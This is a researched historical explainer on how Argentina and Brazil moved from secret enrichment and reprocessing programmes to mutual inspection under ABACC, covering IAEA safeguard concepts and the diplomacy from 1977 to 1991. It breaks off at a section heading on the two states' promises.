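# ABACC: how Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other's nuclear programmes, and whether AI rivals could do the same

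## What could the two countries build, and what do nuclear inspections check?

Argentina and Brazil founded ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, in 1991 as a joint inspectorate to verify that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes this as the only bilateral arrangement of its kind in the world.

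Argentina and Brazil are the two largest countries in South America, and for much of the twentieth century they competed for influence over the rest of the continent. Generals ruled Brazil from 1964 to 1985, and Argentina from 1966 to 1973 and again from 1976 to 1983. Each country's military kept plans for a war against the other, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015). Until 1979 the two governments also argued over Itaipu, a hydroelectric dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building a few kilometres upstream of Argentina. Both countries had wanted nuclear technology since the 1940s. Brigagao and Valle Fonrouge, in *Argentina and Brazil*, attribute this to industry's energy needs, each country's suspicion about the purpose of the other's programme, and Brazil's hope of being counted among the nuclear powers.

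By the end of 1987, Argentina and Brazil had both announced that they could enrich uranium, which they had learned to do in plants outside international inspection. How alarming that was depends on what such plants can produce and how fast.

### Two routes to the material for a bomb

The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material, which is either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers prefer close to 90 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes worldwide, classes enriched uranium as low-enriched below 20 per cent and high-enriched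 at 20 per cent or above.

An enrichment plant does most of its work at low percentages, where it has the most uranium-238 to remove. If the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, turning natural uranium into 4 per cent reactor fuel takes about two-thirds of the separation work needed to reach 90 per cent, and reaching 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths. So a country that makes its own reactor fuel from natural uranium has already done most of the work of making bomb material, and it can do the rest with more of the same machinery.

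The other route is plutonium. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays locked in the used fuel. That fuel is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. Reprocessing means dissolving the fuel and chemically separating the plutonium. A country whose reactors run on natural uranium can take this route without enriching uranium. Argentina had chosen such reactors for its power stations, whereas Brazil had chosen a design that needs enriched fuel, as the Argentine diplomat Rodrigo Mallea explains in *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña*.

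Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses, so owning the plants doesn't show what a government plans to do with them. But it does give a state nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly without having built one. Breakout time measures how long a state needs to go from its permitted position to a forbidden one, such as having enough material for a bomb.

### How much material, and how soon must anyone know?

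Safeguards are accounting and inspection that aim to detect, in time, the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. To plan their work, inspectors need to know how much material matters and what "in time" means. In 1977 an advisory group to the IAEA proposed numbers for both. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements. The IAEA later included them in its official glossary.

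The relevant amount is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out. It includes an allowance for metal lost in conversion and machining, and it differs from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA also publishes estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon.

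| Material in hand | Significant quantity | Time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| High-enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

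The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so the total mass of uranium is larger. At 90 per cent enrichment, about 28 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. At 4 per cent, it takes nearly 1.9 tonnes to contain 75 kg. The threshold for low-enriched uranium is higher partly because the material must be enriched further before it can be used in a weapon, and that process leaves some of the uranium-235 behind.

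These times assume that a cheating state has already built its conversion plants, rehearsed the process with dummy materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They leave out transport and final assembly. The IAEA uses them to decide how often inspectors must look. The detection time, which is the longest time that may pass between a violation and its discovery, has to be shorter than the time the violator needs. One visit a year may be enough for a store of low-enriched uranium, but it would give no useful warning for plutonium metal, which could become bomb parts in ten days.

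### One plant, or the whole country

Inspectors can count only what a government has agreed to show them, and the IAEA has two main kinds of agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons. In an item-specific agreement, the state accepts safeguards on particular things, usually an imported reactor and its fuel, because the exporter insists on it. Inspectors cannot check anything else. In a comprehensive agreement, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, anywhere on its territory, and the IAEA must check the material the state has declared and look for any it has failed to declare.

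Argentina and Brazil accepted safeguards on what they bought abroad but refused them on what their own scientists designed and built. An enrichment plant they built themselves and ran on uranium from their own mines therefore broke no agreement, and no foreigner had a right to visit it.

The usual way to close such a gap is to join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968, whose members without nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive safeguards. Both governments refused to sign. The treaty counts the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states, and every other member permanently gives up nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil called this discriminatory, which it is, and Mallea writes that they also doubted the treaty would ever bring the five to disarm.

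Their other objection is harder to take at face value. It concerned peaceful nuclear explosions, meaning blasts for mining or large civil engineering works. In the 1960s the nuclear powers were studying these seriously, and the IAEA was sponsoring publications about them. The NPT allowed only the five nuclear powers to carry them out, though they could do so for other countries as a service. Argentina and Brazil wanted the right themselves, arguing that if such explosions were a peaceful use for the United States, they were also a peaceful use for other countries. But the device is technically the same as a weapon, as both governments conceded in the agreement that founded ABACC. Until then, whatever they intended, their argument for equal treatment was also an argument for the right to build and test a bomb.

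They took a friendlier view of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in Latin America. Both helped to draft it, and they secured an article allowing peaceful nuclear explosions despite American, British and Soviet opposition. Brazil signed on 9 May 1967 and ratified on 29 January 1968. Argentina signed on 27 September 1967 but did not ratify until 18 January 1994. These dates come from the official status list in the *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (2000) of OPANAL, the agency that oversees the treaty. Dunlap writes that the dam dispute kept both countries from ratifying until 1994, but this is true only of Argentina.

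Brazil's early ratification had little effect because of the treaty's Article 28. Before the ban could take effect for a country, every state in the region had to ratify the treaty, the outside powers had to ratify two protocols, and safeguards agreements with the IAEA had to be in place. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* that a government could waive these conditions and put the treaty into force for itself. Most governments did, but Brazil waited until 30 May 1994, twenty-six years after ratifying. The Dutch government's treaty database, the Verdragenbank, gives that day as the treaty's entry into force for Brazil. Mallea traces the delay on both sides partly to doubts about how far the safeguards would reach and whether the outside powers would keep their commitments.

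### Argentina: Pilcaniyeu and Ezeiza

Staying out of the NPT had few consequences until May 1974, when India, another non-member, exploded a nuclear device after receiving foreign nuclear help. The exporting countries then tightened their terms. Canada reopened its contract to build Argentina's second power reactor and transfer the technology. In 1978 the US Congress passed a law against nuclear exports to countries without comprehensive safeguards, and the Carter administration suspended the supply of enriched uranium for a research reactor that Argentina had sold to Peru. Argentina and Brazil separately concluded that they had to master the whole fuel cycle at home, and in the late 1970s each decided to develop the most sensitive parts of the cycle in secret.

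Argentina tried both routes. In 1978 it began a demonstration reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, outside Buenos Aires, and planned to run it by the early 1980s. Technical trouble and lack of money delayed the project, and construction stopped in 1990, according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International by Carlos Feu Alvim, ABACC's first Brazilian secretary, and Leonam dos Santos Guimarães.

Argentina got further with enrichment. Its National Atomic Energy Commission secretly built a gaseous diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu, in the Patagonian province of Río Negro. In such a plant, compressors force a uranium gas through a series of porous barriers, and molecules that contain the lighter uranium-235 pass through slightly more readily than the others. The gain at each barrier is tiny, so the plant needs a great many barriers and a lot of electricity. The military government announced its success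 in November 1983, a few weeks before it handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. Officials explained the project as a response to Carter's cut-off. That is plausible, since Argentina needed fuel for the reactor in Peru, but a government that wanted a bomb would have begun with the same plant.

Pilcaniyeu was a pilot-scale plant with modest output. At the 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro, whose transcript Mallea and colleagues edited, the Brazilian ambassador Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves recalled that a diplomat at Brazil's embassy in Buenos Aires had studied the electricity supply around the site and concluded that it could not power enough compressors for enrichment on any significant scale. CIA's *Argentina* (1985) credited the Argentines with "at least a proof of principle" and did not expect the plant to be fully operational until 1987 or 1988. It added that the country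 was still acquiring facilities that could support a weapons effort.

### Brazil: the German deal and the parallel programme

Brazil first tried to buy what Argentina was building. In 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany for eight power reactors and fuel-cycle technology, all under strict safeguards. The United States tried to break the deal, and in 1978, Mallea and colleagues write, it persuaded West Germany to deny Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology. Only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2 on the coast of Rio de Janeiro state, has entered service.

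From 1979 Brazil ran a second nuclear effort alongside the German one. The military ran most of it, the government kept it outside international safeguards, and Brazilians came to call it the parallel programme. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories, staff and budget. The aim was self-reliance, but the programme drew a good deal on foreign help. It bought small quantities of high-enriched uranium from China, and centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe. Much of the money came from exchanging Brazilian uranium concentrate for Iraqi oil.

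The army worked on the plutonium route. From the mid-1980s it planned a small gas-cooled graphite reactor near Rio de Janeiro, fuelled with natural uranium and producing 0.5 megawatts. Non-proliferation experts watch such designs because they make plutonium without enrichment, but this reactor's size is reassuring. A natural-uranium reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces, so the army's would have needed more than forty years of continuous running to make 8 kg. It still had value as a way to learn the technique. The project ran short of money, and the government eventually suspended it.

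The navy pursued enrichment at Aramar, its centre near Iperó in the state of São Paulo, where it developed centrifuges. These machines spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift to the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Centrifuges need far less electricity than gaseous diffusion, so the kind of power shortage that held Pilcaniyeu back was a smaller obstacle at Aramar. After Argentina's announcement in 1983, Brazil's nuclear establishment redoubled its work there, and in September 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil could produce low-enriched uranium with its own technology.

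In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed two large shafts that the air force had dug at a site in the Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil, and reported that they were for testing nuclear explosives. Brazil's government told Argentina that they were repositories for nuclear waste.

In the 1980s neither country had a plant that could produce a significant quantity of fissile material for a bomb on an industrial scale. Argentina had demonstrated enrichment by diffusion but lacked the electricity to exploit it, and its reprocessing plant was unfinished. Brazil had a working centrifuge technique and small amounts of purchased high-enriched uranium. The IAEA's conversion times of days or weeks apply only to a country that has already made the non-nuclear parts of a weapon, and there is no sign that either had. When Argentina made its announcement, *Folha de São Paulo* reported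 on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon, though it was still years from being able to. Still, both countries were moving towards latency, and by 1987 Brazil had an enrichment method that it could scale up by adding machines.

### Was there an arms race?

For a long time outsiders assumed that Argentina had a nuclear weapons programme. They reasoned, as *Argentina's nuclear ambition* (Hymans, 2009) sums it up, that a country which pursued full technological independence and resisted the non-proliferation regime must want a bomb. US intelligence analysts were more cautious. In *Argentina's Nuclear Policies in Light of the Falklands Defeat*, an estimate from September 1982, after Argentina had lost the Falklands War to Britain, they found no military component in the Argentine programme but professed "great uncertainty" about Argentine intentions. According to the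 Wilson Center's account, they thought that the military leaders were emotionally drawn to a weapons option but now had less capacity to pursue it.

The Cachimbo shafts are the strongest evidence of intent on the Brazilian side, because a country with no thought of a nuclear explosion has little reason to drill test shafts. The government gave its waste explanation after reports in the Brazilian press caught it by surprise. In 1984 Brazil's foreign ministry had looked for support in Brasília for a joint renunciation of nuclear explosions and found none. Some Brazilian officers said openly that the country ought to have a weapons programme as insurance against Argentina. But a shaft costs far less than bomb material, and in 1986 Brazil had no device to put in one. Roberto Ornstein, then a senior official of the Argentine atomic energy commission, later guessed that one of the armed services,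 or a group within it, had taken an early step on its own initiative. His guess is easy to believe because each service had its own budget and laboratories.

The junta's 1983 announcement is weaker evidence. It revealed a capability that the government had hidden for years, and the CIA's *The Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) predicted that an enrichment plant without safeguards would deepen suspicion of military aims. After losing the Falklands War, Argentine officers did discuss how nuclear weapons might help their claim to the islands, but by then they were about to lose power, and they had Britain in mind.

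Argentines have argued over whether their nuclear programme was meant to produce a weapon. Alfonsín's government set up a commission that investigated the atomic energy agency and found no intention to build one. The diplomat Julio Carasales went further in *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't*, arguing that the programme never had a weapon as its goal. He relied on the lack of any decree ordering a bomb. *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000), a letter to the journal that had printed his essay, objected that a missing decree cannot show that no weapons programme existed. The objection is sound, since a government that can hide an enrichment plant for five years can also pursue a weapon without written orders. What the two states failed to do is better evidence. A junta in a hurry for a bomb would have found Pilcaniyeu the electricity it needed, and it would not have let the reprocessing plant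 at Ezeiza fall years behind schedule.

Historians disagree about how dangerous the rivalry was. Some hold that by the late 1970s each government had real fears about the other's nuclear aims, and that the rivalry could have become an arms race. Others deny that the danger was ever acute. They point out that neither country had sensitive technology on an industrial scale, that Argentines and Brazilians did not see each other as enemies the way Indians and Pakistanis do, and that both countries resented American pressure more than they feared each other. Mallea and colleagues largely agree with the second group. They found few advocates of a bomb, and those few had no political influence.

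Much of their evidence comes from the memories of retired diplomats and nuclear officials, and the editors warn that such witnesses tend to make the past look smoother than the documents show. At a workshop in Israel in 1996, nobody disputed the claim that the shafts had seriously worried officials and scientists on both sides. Sixteen years later, in Rio, Ornstein remembered only "some bewilderment". The same research also found that in October 1985, a month before the first meeting between Alfonsín and Sarney, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu, which suggests that Brazil's military was concerned about the site.

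The two views are compatible if one separates technology from weapons. The two countries competed in technology. Brazil sped up work at Aramar because Argentina was ahead, and Mallea describes each side as habitually keeping rough technical parity with the other. An arms race requires at least one government to have decided to build weapons, and there is no evidence from archives or witnesses that either had. If neither had by 1991, there was no arms race for ABACC to end, though it may have prevented one. Mallea and colleagues leave open how Brazil would have reacted in 1983 if its diplomat had found enough electricity at Pilcaniyeu to run the plant on an industrial scale.

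## How did secrecy give way to inspection between 1977 and 1991?

Brazil had to judge Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant by its electricity supply because no Brazilian could go inside. In July 1991, less than eight years after Argentina revealed the plant, the two governments agreed to open their nuclear activities to each other's inspectors. The earliest known version of this idea came from a member of the US Congress, before Argentina revealed the plant.

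### Findley's proposal and the dam

Paul Findley, a Republican from Illinois, visited Buenos Aires and Brasília in August 1977. He suggested that the two countries calm suspicion in Washington and elsewhere by renouncing nuclear explosives and inspecting each other's plants, without joining the NPT. In September, when Latin American leaders came to Washington for the signing of the Panama Canal treaties, he took the idea to Argentina's president, Jorge Videla, and to Brazil's vice-president, Adalberto Pereira dos Santos.

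*Official Mission to Washington, DC* (1977), by Pereira, describes his meeting with Findley in one paragraph. Findley told him that he spoke only for himself, and handed over a letter. Pereira replied that Brazil wanted nuclear energy and had no interest in nuclear arms, intending to end the conversation there. Argentina's foreign minister, Oscar Montes, visited Pereira straight afterwards. By Pereira's account, they discussed the health of Montes's predecessor and the wording of a declaration on Panama, but not inspections.

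Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the proposal at once, though Montes was more hopeful. That November, when Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, toured the region, Argentina agreed in principle to ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco and postpone its reprocessing plant if Brazil did the same. Vance then went to Brazil but secured no agreement there. Mallea and colleagues found that Argentine officials tried repeatedly in later years to interest Brazil in mutual inspection.

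The two governments were also still quarrelling over Itaipu, because Argentina planned its own dam downstream on the Paraná, at Corpus. Both dams depended on the same fall in the river, so higher water behind Corpus would reduce the power Itaipu could generate. Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues (2015), in *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts*, write that Itaipu put the Argentine project at risk.

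Brazil and Argentina each insisted at different times on settling their dispute over the dam before cooperating on nuclear matters. Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, did so in 1974. Argentina did so in August 1979, when it refused a request from Brazil's foreign ministry to add nuclear matters to the two countries' joint agenda. Between 1967 and 1979 Brazil tried three times to start work on a nuclear agreement and Argentina tried once, all without success.

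General João Figueiredo, who became Brazil's president in 1979, had lived in Argentina as a child during his family's exile, and he wanted to settle the dam dispute within his first year. In October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed an agreement in which Argentina accepted the Itaipu dam and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the rules for using that stretch of the river.

Nuclear cooperation followed within seven months. In January 1980 Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, sent Brazil a proposal for scientific exchange and technical consultation. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves and an Argentine diplomat, Raúl Estrada Oyuela, drafted the agreement. Figueiredo signed it in Buenos Aires in May, on the first visit by a Brazilian head of state since 1935. He and his host, Videla, were both generals, so the two countries made their first nuclear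 agreement before either returned to democracy. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* dates the start of cooperation earlier, when nuclear officials traded technical information for years before the diplomats, and finally the presidents, took an interest.

The agreement gave neither side a right to see the other's plants. Argentina kept building Pilcaniyeu in secret for three years after signing, and Brazil's parallel programme grew over the same period.

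### A declaration that Brazil could not agree on

Before Argentina's military government announced its enrichment success in November 1983, its last president, Reynaldo Bignone, wrote to tell Figueiredo. Argentina informed the other Latin American governments through their ambassadors in Buenos Aires. Castro Neves recalled that the news still came as a surprise in Brasília, but Figueiredo sent his congratulations. The world soon learned most of what the letter contained, so its value was as a courtesy, which Brazil returned four years later.

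Brazil made the next proposal. On 3 December 1983, a week before Raúl Alfonsín took office, Brazil's foreign minister, Ramiro Saraiva Guerreiro, met his future counterpart, Dante Caputo. Saraiva Guerreiro suggested a joint declaration that neither country intended to produce nuclear explosives, worded so that neither gave up its claim to nuclear technology. Caputo thought this was a very good idea.

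In the same month, the presidents of the Brazilian and Argentine physics societies, Fernando de Souza Barros and Luis Másperi, went further and signed a declaration asking their governments to agree on nuclear collaboration and mutual control. In July 1984 the two societies and their Mexican counterpart called for mutual inspections across Latin America, and the Argentine and Brazilian societies then issued a joint declaration every year. Freire Junior and colleagues credit the physicists with suggesting and even beginning the inspections, but Souza Barros co-wrote that article, and the diplomats were already talking by the time he signed the declaration. Some scientists' proposals did reach the ministries. In July 1985 Brazil's foreign ministry analysed one by the physicist José Goldemberg on nuclear relations with Argentina. It objected to some of the concepts and to the timing, which was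 just before a conference to review the NPT.

Guerreiro's idea passed to Roberto Abdenur, a diplomat on his staff, and Jorge Sábato, an under-secretary in the Argentine foreign ministry. *Brazil-Argentina. Nuclear energy* (1985), Abdenur's secret memorandum to Guerreiro, describes a year of quiet conversations with Sábato on the margins of meetings about trade and debt. Abdenur had argued, as a personal opinion, that if either country built a nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes, a race would inevitably follow, because in practice nobody could tell a peaceful device from a military one. He added that in front of third parties both countries should go on defending their right to nuclear energy in all its forms. Sábato agreed. He also told Abdenur that Argentina would enrich uranium only up to 20 per cent, the threshold for high-enriched uranium.

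They planned to have Figueiredo and Alfonsín issue the declaration when they next met. Alfonsín approved. Figueiredo had no objection in principle but wanted every government body with a stake in the nuclear programme to examine the text, and it got no further. Some officials doubted the moment was right, and some feared others would read the declaration as a retreat from Brazil's nuclear claims. Abdenur told Sábato there was no consensus. He assured him that Brazil was not contemplating explosives and said that, since there had been no formal contact between the governments, the matter had been a "hypothetical exercise between the two of us".

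Abdenur reported approval at high levels, whereas Mallea and colleagues describe a complete lack of support, but the result was the same. On 11 February 1985, a month after he wrote, the Brazilian government's *Guidelines for the Autonomous Brazilian Nuclear Program* (1985) cast doubt on his assurance. They included a Project Solimões, which envisaged building the "peaceful nuclear devices" that Brazil's diplomats had just offered to renounce.

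The Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* seems too generous in concluding that these talks kept both sides comfortably aware of each other's intentions and prevented a nuclear rivalry. The talks showed that the two foreign ministries trusted each other, but they gave Argentina no information about Solimões or the shafts the Brazilian air force was preparing at Cachimbo. Before the end of 1985, a Brazilian military crew was inspecting Pilcaniyeu from the air.

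### Argentina asks for inspections

In February 1985 Alfonsín suggested a regional system of nuclear safeguards to Tancredo Neves, Brazil's president-elect. Neves fell ill and died before taking office, and his running mate, José Sarney, became president. In March Alfonsín narrowed the proposal to Argentina and Brazil.

In May 1985, the Argentine foreign ministry's directorate for nuclear affairs, under the diplomat Adolfo Saracho, set out Argentina's ideas in two memoranda prepared for a visit by Sarney's foreign minister, Olavo Setúbal. The first, *Cooperation with Brazil in the Field of Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1985), called for a "mutual guarantees regime" covering material, equipment and plants in both countries. The two governments would declare their programmes peaceful, meet regularly to tell each other what they were doing, and give notice of new plants and significant changes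 to old ones. Each could also visit the other's plants, on terms to be agreed case by case.

The next day, Saracho wrote to Sábato in *Cooperation with Brazil on Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1985). He kept the regime as the goal but left the visits out of the interim measures. He wrote that the regime was meant to prevent an arms race, provide a model for the rest of Latin America, and bring the two nuclear industries closer together so that they could win customers in the region.

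Both papers rejected IAEA safeguards as a model. Saracho's directorate objected that such inspections would expose designs and other industrial secrets, and would spend a lot of money monitoring equipment useless for making weapons. The system that Argentina and Brazil adopted in 1990 and 1991 nevertheless relies on regular accounts and inspections, and they invited the IAEA to take part. In 1985 even the government pressing for openness wanted much less of it than both governments later accepted.

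Historians differ over how much of this came from Findley. *American Seeds of ABACC* treats his 1977 proposal as the source of the agency's core ideas. Saracho's directorate described the regime as an Argentine initiative dating from a political decision in 1984. Both accounts can be true. In January 1984 a US State Department official told the Argentine embassy in Washington that the United States would welcome either a joint renunciation of nuclear explosives or a system of mutual inspection, which were Findley's two points. The American idea had therefore reached Buenos Aires at least twice before Argentina adopted something like it, but no Argentine document credits Findley.

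Setúbal listened sympathetically in Buenos Aires and promised to consult the rest of his government. While Argentina waited, two incidents strained relations. On 1 September the newspaper *Correio Braziliense* reported that Brazil's army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, wanted the country to build a nuclear bomb. The president of the Senate and the leader of the majority in Congress also spoke in favour of one. Argentina's ambassador, Rafael Vázquez, asked for a meeting with Setúbal the next day. Several members of the government came out against a bomb, and Sarney said that he would not allow one. He let Argentina know that he would soon tell the United Nations that Brazil's programme was purely peaceful.

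The second incident was the flight over Pilcaniyeu by a single aircraft, which Saracho, in *Overflight by Brazilian Military Plane at Pilcaniyeu Uranium Enrichment Plant* (1985), identified by its registration number and its pilot's name. The plane, a Brazilian air force Bandeirante, left Bariloche at 9.33 in the morning with a flight plan for Puerto Montt in Chile, to the west. It then turned round and passed over the plant at 9.47 and again at 9.50. The head of the plant reported it, and on 10 October Saracho recommended a protest to Brazil, perhaps a confidential one to keep it out of the newspapers.

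In *Brazil-Argentina. Cooperation on Nuclear Energy* (1985), a note to Sarney dated 29 October, Setúbal recommended offering Argentina a joint statement of peaceful purposes and a working group of diplomats and technicians. Foreign suppliers were making it harder for both countries to buy equipment, and he thought a display of friendship would help. He also wanted the statement worded so that it conceded nothing to foreign pressure for controls, because Brazil was behind Argentina and needed the freedom to catch up.

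The Argentine delegation brought a stronger proposal to Brasília on 12 November. The draft *Joint Declaration on Regional Nuclear Policy* (1985) contained a fourth point committing both presidents to "implement a system of mutual guarantees". The delegation argued that such a system would prove the two countries' good faith without the NPT or the Treaty of Tlatelolco, still allow uses such as nuclear propulsion, and end talk of a nuclear race. The Brazilians called the arguments valid but declined, because they thought announcing a system might increase outside pressure on both countries instead of reducing it.

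The foreign ministry was franker with Sarney. The Brazilian government's *Brazil-Argentina. Cooperation on Nuclear Affairs* (1985), a memorandum written after the meeting, reported that the ministry, the National Security Council and the nuclear energy commission thought mutual guarantees might be premature and wanted to study how they would affect Brazil's parity with Argentina. Another ministry paper from that month recommended the working group as a counterweight to any more specific Argentine suggestion. The journalist Isabel Fleck's *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão nuclear, diz ex-presidente* quotes that paper alongside an interview in which Sarney said the refusal was meant to avoid admitting how far behind Brazil was. He denied that he had been trying to please the military.

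Sarney and Alfonsín met for the first time on 29 and 30 November 1985, at Foz do Iguaçu on the border. On arrival Alfonsín offered to visit the Itaipu dam, which Argentine governments had opposed for more than a decade, and the two presidents went together. Their Joint Declaration on Nuclear Policy set up the working group and affirmed that both programmes were peaceful, but it left out Argentina's fourth point. In a letter dated 22 January 1986, the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations asked for the declaration to be circulated to all member states.

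### The presidents visit the plants

The working group was formed in July 1986. That month the two presidents also signed a dozen protocols on economic integration. One of these, signed three months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, required each country to notify the other promptly of a nuclear accident.

Folha de São Paulo's *Serra Do Cachimbo May Be Nuclear Test Site* (1986) described a finished shaft, 320 metres deep and one metre wide, that had taken workers on the secret project a year to drill and line. The newspaper reported that the test area was due to be ready in 1991. Sarney's spokesman quoted him as saying that no such document had ever reached his desk, and the general who headed his military staff called the story "absolutely untrue".

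In 2005 Sarney gave a different version on Brazilian television. MercoPress (2005) reported him as saying that he had learned in 1986 that the armed forces had drilled the hole to test a nuclear explosive, had ordered them to fill it in, and had kept the matter secret so as not to offend Argentina. If this is right, the explanation about nuclear waste that Brazil's government gave Argentina was false, whether or not Sarney knew it at the time. His memory may not be exact, since his successor sealed one of the shafts in 1990. Saracho recalled that relations were very good at the time and that Argentina's government asked for no further reassurance.

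Alfonsín instead offered to show Brazil more. In December 1986 Brazil invited Argentine nuclear inspectors to its Institute of Nuclear Energy Research in São Paulo, which the navy ran. Alfonsín then invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, the plant that a Brazilian crew had gone out of its way to see two years before. The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* calls the invitation to Pilcaniyeu unprecedented and explains that Argentina knew how much the plant worried Brazil.

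Sarney went in July 1987 with Brazilian technicians, who were surprised by what they found. He told Fleck the visit showed that Argentina was ten years ahead of Brazil. That is hard to believe about enrichment, because within two months he announced Brazil's own success with a method that used far less electricity than Argentina's. The visit ended with the Declaration of Viedma, in which both governments said they intended to end the secrecy around their programmes.

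Brazil reciprocated in early September 1987, when Sarney sent an adviser, the ambassador Rubens Ricupero, to Buenos Aires with a letter telling Alfonsín that Brazil had mastered enrichment. Sarney announced it to the public only afterwards. Ricupero later said that the news itself made agreement easier, because Brazil's nuclear establishment had been very reluctant to accept limits while Argentina was ahead. Now, he said, "it was as if we had tied the game". Sábato publicly defended the Brazilian programme as absolutely legitimate.

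The other gesture was an invitation to Aramar, the navy's enrichment centre. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, advised Sarney against it because he expected each disclosure to lead to demands for another. Sarney overruled him, and Alfonsín visited in April 1988. Nazareth's prediction proved correct. At the end of the visit the presidents signed the Declaration of Iperó, which turned the working group into a Permanent Committee that would meet every 120 days, alternating between the two countries, to discuss all nuclear matters between them. In November 1988 both presidents went to Ezeiza, where Argentina showed Brazil its unfinished reprocessing plant.

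By then Brazil had accepted, one at a time, most of the measures that Saracho's directorate had listed in 1985 and that Brazil had first refused as a package. The two countries had a joint declaration, a fixed schedule of meetings, a habit of giving advance notice, and a series of visits on agreed terms.

The two countries still had no way to check each other's nuclear activities. A president who walks through an enrichment plant with his engineers can learn what kind of machines it contains and roughly how many, but not how much uranium has gone through them, how far the operators enriched it, or where the product is now. To find that out, someone has to keep records of the material, measure it, and come back regularly to compare the two. Each visit also depended on an invitation, which the next president could withhold.

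### From a committee to an agency

In 1989 Argentina elected Carlos Menem and Brazil elected Fernando Collor de Mello, both from parties that had opposed the outgoing governments. *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published two articles that May warning of a possible setback. In October the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, brought Argentine and Brazilian officials together in Montevideo and urged them to adopt mutual safeguards.

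Menem and Collor met in Buenos Aires in July 1990 and endorsed the earlier nuclear accords. Collor then put José Luiz de Santana Carvalho in charge of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, and Carvalho later played a large part in dismantling the military's parallel programme. On 18 September 1990 Collor held a public ceremony at Cachimbo to seal one of the shafts. Later that month he told the United Nations that Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions. Guerreiro had suggested this promise in 1983, but the Brazilian bureaucracy had blocked it. Collor now made it without waiting for Argentina.

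Collor had reason to want the matter closed. That same month his science minister, Goldemberg, the physicist whose proposal the foreign ministry had criticised in 1985, revealed that the new president had received a classified 50-page document in which the armed forces set out plans for a nuclear weapons programme. The plans are weaker evidence than a decision to build would be, and no president is known to have approved them. But they show that the idea had survived five years of joint declarations, and that the visits to Pilcaniyeu and Aramar had not uncovered it.

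In November 1990 Collor and Menem met at Foz do Iguaçu, where Sarney had put off Alfonsín's proposal five years earlier. Their Declaration on a Common Nuclear Policy created the Common System of Accounting and Control (SCCC), a single set of rules for both countries to account for their nuclear material and inspect each other. They also agreed to negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA and to take the steps needed to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force for them. NEI Magazine dates the start of reciprocal inspections to this declaration.

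Two governments can hold committee meetings with the diplomats they already have, but common accounts require staff to receive each country's figures, compare them, send inspectors and decide what to do when the numbers disagree. On 18 July 1991, eight months after setting the accounting rules, the two countries signed the Bilateral Agreement at Guadalajara in Mexico. In it they gave up nuclear explosives of every kind, including those for peaceful purposes, and created ABACC to apply the Common System.

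## How is ABACC organised, and who inspects whom?

The Bilateral Agreement came into force on 12 December 1991, when the two governments exchanged ratifications in Vienna. It has twenty-two articles and a short annex, and the English translation fills fewer than ten pages of the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (2000). At Argentina and Brazil's request, the IAEA also circulated the text to its members as *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina and the Federative Republic of Brazil*, which specialists usually cite by its number, INFCIRC/395.

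### What the two states promised

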